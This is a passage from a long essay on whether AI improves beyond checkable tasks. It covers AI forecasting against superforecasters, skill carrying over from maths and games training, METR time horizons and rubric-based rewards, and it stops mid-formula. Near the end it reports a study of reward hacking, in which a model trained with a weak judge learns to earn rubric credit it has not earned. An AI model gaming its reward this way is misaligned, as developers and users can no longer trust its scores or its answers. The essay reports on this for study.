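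Another problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both the cue and the outcome. Companies often hire consultants when they are already in trouble, so hiring consultants might be correlated with failure in their records even if the consultants help. More records of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. Researchers can avoid it by assigning consultants to companies at random, but they can't run such an experiment to study the effects of war.

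Finally, some events are hard to foresee. If the best combination of the available cues has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, it accounts for 9% of the variation, and training on ten million cases won't raise that figure. A machine could still do better by finding new cues, as meteorologists did, if any exist.

### What superforecasters achieved

Forecasts of world events are a good test of Sotala's argument because human experts did badly at them in Tetlock's long study. That work dates to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). If the experts failed because the future is unpredictable, machines should fail too.

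Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, weakened that explanation. Participants competed to estimate the probabilities of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by June 2012 or North Korea launching a new type of missile by May 2014. The project called its best participants superforecasters.

It measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is

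2 × (p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 every time. (Some researchers leave out the 2, which halves all the scores.)

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.42, one who says 50% will average 0.5, and one who says 100% will average 0.6.

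In the project's first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, according to Sotala. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 65% chance would score about 0.25, and one who always gave it 57% would score about 0.37. Some of this gap must be luck, since the project picked out superforecasters by their results. But luck alone wouldn't have lasted, and in the second year they did even better, scoring 0.07. The improvement is harder to interpret, because scores also depend on how difficult the year's questions are.

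Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. They reportedly did about 30% better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. That figure comes from a newspaper column that cited an unnamed participant in the project, and the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it.

Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects of their questions. They broke each question into smaller ones and researched those. One question was whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed the ways it could have got there. Israel or Palestinian enemies could have poisoned Arafat, or someone could have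 contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each possibility made a positive result more likely. Superforecasters also did better in teams, and they distinguished between chances as close as 3% and 4%. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5% made the forecasts less accurate.

This success is consistent with the two conditions for expertise. The participants answered many questions and got a clear verdict on each, usually within a year or so. Accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away. Kahneman and Klein had called only long-term forecasting impossible, and the superforecasters' results did little to contradict that.

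### Training and testing on past questions

A forecasting question that has already resolved is a checkable task. A developer can show a model the question and the news that was available when it was open, ask for a probability, and use the Brier score as the reward. The model can practise on thousands of such questions without waiting for anything to happen. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten reports that the first thing a model trained this way seems to learn is to check each claim against several sources.

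The model's pretraining text may already contain the answer. If it includes reports of who won an election, for example, the model can name the winner without predicting anything. Developers therefore use questions that resolved after the text was collected, a method called retrodiction. But a search tool can still reveal the answer. A web page with an early date may have been edited since, and a search for a politician's name may return an article that mentions the politician's later resignation.

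*AI forecasting bots incoming* discusses an early system that its developers had tested on past events, giving the model and a human crowd access to the same amount of recent information. One critic asked how they had dealt with leaked answers, and offered to bet that the system would do worse on events that had not happened yet.

The safest test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers. The two main comparisons of machines with skilled human forecasters both do this.

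### Machines against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that the best language model still trailed superforecasters in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, and several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

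Cassi's system works rather like Bill Flack does. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

The benchmark has two types of question. Programs generate "dataset questions" from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. Machines have an advantage here because the work is mostly looking up data and calculating how often something usually happens. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters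 on these too.

| Type of question | What it tests | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Finding data and estimating how often things happen | Many systems probably ahead of superforecasters |
| Market | Judging one-off events | One named system ranked slightly ahead |
| Both together | Overall accuracy | Several systems about level |

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that this cannot replace a contest in which humans and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Hatch works for Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, and so has a stake in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says that its adjustment becomes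 less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

The comparison also puts machines at a disadvantage by setting a single model against the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out about an earlier round. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, because individual errors partly cancel out, so a system that equals the median is probably better than most of the individuals.

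Metaculus runs the kind of contest Hatch asks for, but with its own professional forecasters ("Pros") instead of Good Judgment's. The Pros and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of ten leading bots in each season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won.

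| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is so small compared with the variation between questions that, if the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the individual rankings, human Pros still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. Choosing good bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

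Bots have risen just as quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to people and machines. In the summer of 2025, a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551. In the spring of 2026, the best bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer tournament and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Luck can matter a lot over fifty questions, but the Cup, ForecastBench and the contest with the Pros all show machines gaining on people.

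Machines may be strongest in finance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, judged the bots very slightly better than the best people in that field and very slightly worse at everything else. It describes a founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Profits like that depend on speed as well as accuracy, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, since the system had already taken the easy profits.

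### Is there room above the best humans?

These results show that the best systems are now roughly as good as the best people. They don't yet show who was right about the limits of prediction, because systems should reach this level either way. Machines should then stop improving if people are already close to the limit, and keep improving if people are far from it.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that forecasts of world events contain a large "irreducible error", which is error due to chance that no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

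In a 2010 study, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and found the markets only 3% more accurate on sport and 6% more accurate on box office takings. This is some evidence that the limits on human experts also apply to machines, because if all the knowledge in a market adds so little, a cleverer forecaster might not add much either.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a poor guide to the limits of forecasting, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches hard to predict. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, the Pros beat that baseline by 0.13. World events are therefore more predictable than football, but this doesn't show how much forecasts could still improve.

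The essay then estimates the remaining room by analogy. On a scale where the Pros score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, it supposes that machines will eventually surpass people by as much as

- prediction markets surpassed simple statistical models, which gives a score of 56;
- an elite forecasting team called Samotsvety surpassed ordinary superforecasters, which gives 65;
- chess programs have surpassed human champions, which gives 85.

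Suppose that a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance, and the event is going to happen. On average, the three hypothetical machines would give it a 54%, 56% and 62% chance. The essay acknowledges how rough these numbers are. The chess comparison is particularly doubtful because chess involves no luck, so it can't be used to judge how predictable politics is. But even the most generous estimate is far from certainty, so a machine could be far better than any person at forecasting and still be wrong often.

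It is too early to tell whether machines will level off at the human level. The bots' score against the Pros improved by one point between spring and summer 2026, well within chance. A system passing through the human level would look much the same over a single season as one that has stopped there.

### Weeks or decades?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events in the near future. A new entry appears on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard after about ten days and on the main one after 50, so its ranking at first depends on questions that resolve within weeks. In the spring contest between bots and Pros, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions that all resolved between January and May 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists questions such as the average US petrol price in April and how warm March would be compared with earlier years. A system built in 2026 can't yet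 have a track record on questions that take three years to resolve.

The results therefore show skill only at short-range questions, where feedback is clear and fairly quick and superforecasters had already shown that people can do well. Machines have matched the best people at a task people can learn, but they have not yet shown that they can do what Tetlock's experts failed to do.

AI systems will answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7% and the other at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The systems considered the number of different cold viruses, the time that drug trials take and people's reluctance to use nasal sprays. The agreement among the three forecasts is reassuring about the systems' reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence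 of accuracy, since all three could share the same mistake and nobody will know until 2040.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict, and multi-year forecasts have more time to do so. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that the number of colds depends on whether people install better ventilation, and that they may not bother if a trusted forecaster says colds will become rare anyway.

Strategists also need conditional forecasts, which the tournaments hardly test. For example, a company considering a new market wants to know what will happen if it enters and what will happen if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the main open problems in the field. Feedback on them is always incomplete, because the company can choose only one option and never learns what would have happened under the other.

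Past questions are less useful for training models to make long-range forecasts than short-range ones. For a model to practise on a five-year question that has already resolved, its pretraining text must end before those five years began, or it may already know what happened. Current models are trained on text from well after that point. To get a model that is good at ten-year questions, a developer must either use one trained only on old text or hope that skill at short-range questions carries over.

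## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to hard-to-check ones?

As with ten-year forecasts, developers have few graded examples of business strategies and philosophical arguments to train models on. Models will get much better at this work only if someone finds new ways to grade it or if training on other tasks carries over.

### Toner's two questions

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where beyond maths and coding developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much the gains on automatically graded tasks will carry over to other work. Toner argues that AI can keep advancing rapidly only if the answer to at least one of these questions is favourable.

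Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. For example, finding out whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical requires a laboratory. By contrast, a program can easily check whether a poem follows strict rules, even though no single poem is the right answer. So having right answers does not by itself determine which fields are open to large-scale training.

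There is already some spillover. Models trained heavily on maths and code have learned to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and to split a problem into parts. Both habits should help with almost any task that requires thinking in steps. But when a model improves at a hard-to-check task, it is often hard to tell whether skill carried over from other training or the developer found a better way to grade that task. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, did well at a task far from maths, but OpenAI said only that it had used reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. The company may have found a way to grade web research on a large scale, or its maths and code training may have made the model so quick to learn that it needed only a little practice at browsing.

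Toner's best guess combines the two. Automatic grading spreads to a few more fields, which cover only a small share of what people want from AI, and carry-over is strong enough for a model to master each remaining field from a small, hand-built training set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples. Toner is unsure how broad a "field" would be. If one training set could cover "be a personal assistant", developers might need only a few dozen sets. If booking flights and scheduling meetings needed separate sets, developers would need thousands, and someone would have to supply good feedback for each.

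Even if skills carry over well, models might not get far past human level on hard-to-check tasks. Toner notes that pretraining pushes a model towards human-level performance, because the model learns to reproduce human writing, while training with automatic grading has no such limit. AlphaZero, an AI system trained this way, learned Go by playing against itself and far surpassed the best human players.

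### What would count as evidence?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss whether skill carries over to hard-to-check tasks. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, a system that books travel will encounter unusual cases its developers did not foresee, and it often has to learn to handle them while doing real work in organisations.

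Cotra asks what would happen if training on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, made models so good at learning that they needed little real experience. Narayanan agrees that strong carry-over from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against the speed limit. But Cotra explains that carry-over is hard to test because researchers need to know what the model trained on, and AI companies don't tell them.

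Narayanan also distinguishes tasks by how much harm errors do. A weak draft from a research tool does little harm, because the user can discard it, but a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing has spent the user's money. An agent could therefore have most of the skill a task requires and still not be very useful. Narayanan would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

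### A controlled experiment

Researchers can avoid the problem of secret training data by doing the training themselves. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had been pretrained but could not yet answer questions reliably.

Comparisons between maths training and chat training usually change both the prompts the model practises on and how it is rewarded. Yin and colleagues varied these separately. Every run made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts and used the same optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into changes to the model.

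The prompts came from three collections. The first contained competition maths problems. The second contained questions with known answers, mostly about science and engineering, with some on business, economics and history. The third contained open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a checker or a reward model provided the reward, and the reward model did not have access to the known answers.

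The researchers then tested each model on maths problems (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval). In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the tested model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score is how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer, adjusted for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths | Code | Conversation |
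|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| General questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| General questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Maths and code scores were nearly the same whatever the model trained on. The model trained on chat did almost as well in maths as the one trained on maths, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The gap was wider on harder competition problems, where the chat-trained model scored 11.7% and the maths-trained model 14.3%. Conversation scores varied much more with the training data, from 29.9 to 61.2.

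The pattern held on a model twice the size, which scored 35.6 on conversation after maths training with a checker and 63.6 after chat training with a reward model. The pattern also held with two smaller reward models.

### Why carry-over ran mostly one way

Checking only the final answer does not reward a model for being clear, helpful or complete. More checkable data may not solve this. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner from the same starting point on 46 times as many general questions, and it scored only 30.3 in conversation.

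Changing the reward alone was not enough either. The model improved most when the reward covered the right qualities and the prompts let it show them. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points in conversation when training used the general questions, but only 4.4 when it used maths prompts, presumably because two correct solutions to a maths problem don't differ much in the ways that matter in a chat.

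Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 after maths training may have come from the model learning to answer questions at all, rather than from skill in maths carrying over to conversation. On Arena-Hard, another conversation test, about a quarter of the model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit before maths training, and only 3% did afterwards. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that could already hold a conversation, and found that skill in maths hardly carried over. Maths training with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with a reward model raised it to 35.1.

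Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already contain some information about what correct reasoning looks like. If so, the chat-trained model did get some feedback on correctness, and the near-equal maths scores don't show that a model can learn mathematics without such feedback.

Alternatively, the training may have mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. The researchers gave several versions of the model 32 tries at each of 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition.

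| Model | Solved on a single try, on average | Solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| After maths training | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| After chat training | 11.7% | 36.7% |

Maths training nearly doubled the model's success rate on a single try but added much less to the set of problems it could solve at all. A thousand chat prompts also produced most of the gain in maths. If the model already had the ability, the experiment is better evidence about how to draw out a skill than about how to teach a new one.

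The experiment also bears on Toner's guess that training on graded tasks would let a model learn other fields from little data. When the model trained on maths first and then on the same 5,000 chat prompts, it scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval, below the 61.2 it reached with chat training alone. On Arena-Hard, the two versions scored about the same. So training on maths first didn't help the model learn more from the chat prompts. When chat training came first, the maths training that followed lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, which suggests that training on checkable tasks can weaken other skills.

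These results come from small models that wrote single replies without long reasoning, and each run lasted about three hours on eight chips. Leading companies train far larger models for far longer, and habits such as checking one's own work may carry over better at that scale.

The conversation scores are also only a proxy for quality. The reward model was trained on human preferences, and the judge also chooses answers by preference, so chat training may have an advantage because it resembles the test. With a Google model as the judge instead, the scores fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for maths training and from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training. Chat training still scored higher, but the size of its lead depends on the judge.

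Conversation is also only partly hard to check, because ratings of it are noisy but arrive quickly. The experiment doesn't test whether maths training helps on tasks with slow feedback, such as writing a business plan whose results take five years to appear.

### Carry-over from games

Games come closer to the case that Cotra and Narayanan discussed, because a player has to act, see what happens and adjust. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built more than 360 game tasks in which the model sees the board as a grid of text characters. They trained another small Qwen model on 100 of the tasks and, for comparison, trained copies on 100 maths problems and 100 coding problems.

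They then gave each version the same 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection that covers algebra, geometry, graphs and other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Maths | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games beat training on maths by a small margin that is probably not due to chance (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points). Games helped most with algebra, graphs, visual pattern puzzles and other games, while maths training did better on geometry. The cause may be variety rather than anything special about games, since a game can produce a new starting position every time, while a maths problem stays the same.

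A program can score every puzzle in Reasoning Gym, so the experiment shows that skill carries over from one group of checkable tasks to another, but not whether it carries over to hard-to-check ones. On a set of maths competitions and on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, the changes were too small to interpret. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which training on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance in WebShop, a simulated online shop. That is a step towards Narayanan's shopping agent, but mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences.

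### Time horizons in the best models

Outsiders can compare how the best models do on different kinds of task, but they cannot run controlled experiments on those models. The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

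METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, gives the tasks to the model, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks.

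The time horizon for software tasks has grown quickly, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the prediction already looked much too low. But the estimate was very uncertain (95% interval of 5 to 66 hours) because the model could complete nearly every task in the test.

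The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

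The original tasks were also mostly checkable. The newsletter Understanding AI described them as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, unlike much of people's work. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update as evidence about abilities that could speed up AI research.

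Two of the new tasks depend heavily on judgement. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then score. In the other, models score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Meanwhile, some of the abilities METR measures continued to improve exponentially.

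### Real work is different in many ways

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original test.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measures the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these estimates predicted.

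Missing feedback doesn't explain the whole gap. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual abilities were poor. One Claude model could handle only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world, even though the result is easy to check. Models may likewise do badly at work inside a company because the instructions are vague or because they lack background that every employee has.

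The mix of tasks can change too. If employees hand over harder work as models improve, success rates on real tasks will rise slowly even while the models get much better. Cotra raised the same problem in the conversation with Narayanan, about a proposal to track the share of software problems AI solves on the website GitHub. Once AI can solve a certain kind of problem, people use it on all problems of that kind, so the remaining ones are those it can't solve.

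### Good designs, weaker questions

Research requires choosing a question and finding a way to answer it, and models seem to have improved unequally at these two skills. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested both in political science. They asked 19 models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, after reading summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former adviser.

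Graders then compared pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models, and others were doctoral students in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach people more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

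Early models did badly at study design. They typically suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which cannot separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the states. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, nearly all new models from OpenAI and Anthropic beat Snyder's more than half the time. These models looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control happen to create a fair comparison. A very close election is one example, because districts where a party barely won should otherwise resemble those where it barely lost.

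The new models mostly still lost to Snyder on the value of the questions. This result is hard to interpret because the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. It seems to fit the feedback argument, since there are textbook rules for a sound design but none for an important question.

Graders can share a general preference without agreeing about particular cases. If every grader favours Snyder's question 70% of the time but picks the exceptions at random, Snyder will clearly win overall, yet two graders will agree on only 58% of pairs, the rate expected by chance given that preference. Their shared preference might reflect a sense of which questions matter or a liking for a certain style.

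Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it. That could affect how people receive AI research, but it doesn't easily explain these scores, because the graders did not know who had written what. A simpler explanation is that political scientists disagree about what is important. If so, a model has no clear target, and nobody could tell whether it had become better than Snyder.

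The comparison on design may also make the models look better than they are. Snyder's designs had to work with existing data and hold up when the study was carried out, while a model only had to write a convincing proposal. The graders judged the written designs, and no one has run the models' studies.

### Stalled, or rising more slowly?

Models can get better at a hard-to-check task while still failing it, and a test that records only success or failure doesn't show that improvement. A researcher demonstrated this in 2026 by giving one research task to 12 OpenAI models released over about three years.

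The task was to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. A small image-recognition network acts as a judge and must identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A correct reproduction needs both a working judge and players that plan their moves by searching ahead. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 listed requirements each attempt met.

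Almost every attempt at the experiment failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded. But the models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. GPT-3 soon strayed from the task, and GPT-3.5 could define the image classifier but not the rest. OpenAI's o3 got almost everything right but made small errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the two players cooperate instead of compete.

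If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with probability q, it meets all of them with probability q^14, so success can seem sudden even when q rises gradually.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% on each requirement has made a lot of progress, but it will still almost never give a user a finished experiment. A smaller gain, from 80% to 99%, then makes it dependable.

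Some tasks may look uncheckable today because models are still bad at them. No checker can usefully rank attempts that are all hopeless, but once attempts are partly right, a list of requirements can separate the better ones from the worse.

This is a useful warning about pass-or-fail tests, but weak evidence about research taste. The researcher chose the task because recent models can do it, so the results would naturally show a path to success. The newer models' pretraining data may also have included the 2018 paper or other people's code for it. Most importantly, the experiment already existed, so someone could list what a correct copy must contain, which is impossible for a research question that no one has thought of yet.

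METR's results on evaluation design bear more directly on this question. The models failed completely when judged by usefulness, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be barely acceptable without being worth using. Complete failure in a small test also doesn't rule out occasional success. For example, if reviewers rejected all 20 designs in a test, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

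Models have improved at designing evaluations and political science studies, so progress on those tasks has not stalled. Because the graders disagreed, we can't tell whether models have also improved at choosing research questions.

It is hard to tell whether hard-to-check abilities are improving more slowly than checkable ones, because there is no common unit for measuring progress in both. Time horizons on software tasks double within months, but no one knows how many doublings would take a model from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" on a hard-to-check task. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

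Improvement on these hard-to-check tasks does not prove that skill has carried over from checkable ones, because companies may have trained their models directly on research designs, using reward models or examples from experts. In Toner's terms, the gains since January 2026 could come from better grading, from spillover or from both. The companies have not published enough about their training for outsiders to tell.

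## What can stand in for missing feedback in training?

If better grading produced some of the recent gains on hard-to-check tasks, the limit on those gains depends on how good grading can get. In place of an automatic checker, developers can already write rubrics, use other models as judges, have a model check its own work, reward individual steps of reasoning, or turn open questions into ones with a reference answer. These methods all produce scores quickly and in large numbers, but the scores are proxies, so it matters where their information comes from and what happens when a model trains against them for a long time.

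### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric breaks a vague standard into specific criteria. For each training prompt, an expert or a strong model lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and gives each item a weight. A judge model marks every item as met or not met, and the reward is

R = (w_1 × s_1 + … + w_K × s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K),

where w_k is the weight of item k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these three requirements earns 2/3. Training then works as in RLVR. The information comes from whoever wrote the rubric and from the judge's ability to apply it.

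In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a task where they could check the results exactly. They trained Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, on requests with explicit requirements such as length limits and forbidden words. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote the checklists, and one of two open OpenAI models judged the answers. A program scored the trained model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with similar requirements. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with the smaller judge and to 85.0% with the larger one. Training with the exact checker instead of a judge raised it to 88.9%.

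Shorter training runs separated the effect of the checklist from that of the judge.

| Who wrote the checklist | IFEval score, smaller judge | IFEval score, larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Nobody (the true requirements) | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The smaller judge with the true requirements did better than the larger judge with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, so improving the rubric can help more than improving the judge. Scoring checklist items separately beat a single overall verdict by 3.4 points with the smaller judge, probably because errors on separate items partly cancel out, but did slightly worse with the larger judge.

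This is good evidence that a model can learn from imperfect marks. But a program could check the results only because every requirement was exact, and requirements like a word limit are easy to check.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied medical and scientific questions, which no program can grade. They trained a small Qwen model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies rechecked the rubric items that the Qwen model had just begun to earn credit for. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

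| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Late in training, then, the model with the weak judge was mostly learning to get credit it had not earned, which researchers call reward hacking. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, that model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model was still improving when training ended.

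Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, when it implied a required claim without stating it, or when it was on the right topic but never made the required point.

Even a perfect judge would not have solved the whole problem, because a rubric can omit things that matter. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong judge, the three leading models compared its answers with the original model's. Using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, which are much easier to list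 than all the ways an answer could mislead.

When marking rubric items, the three models agreed with human experts about as much as experts agree with one another. This agreement supports the figures on wrong credits. It gives weaker support to the comparison without a rubric, where no human expert confirmed that the answers had become worse.

### More attempts or a better measure?

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of a proxy matters. Suppose a model writes n candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Put the proxy score and the true value on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation v. This v is the proxy's validity. A candidate with a proxy score of x then has an expected true value of v × x, so the average gain from choosing the best-looking candidate is

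gain = v × M_n,

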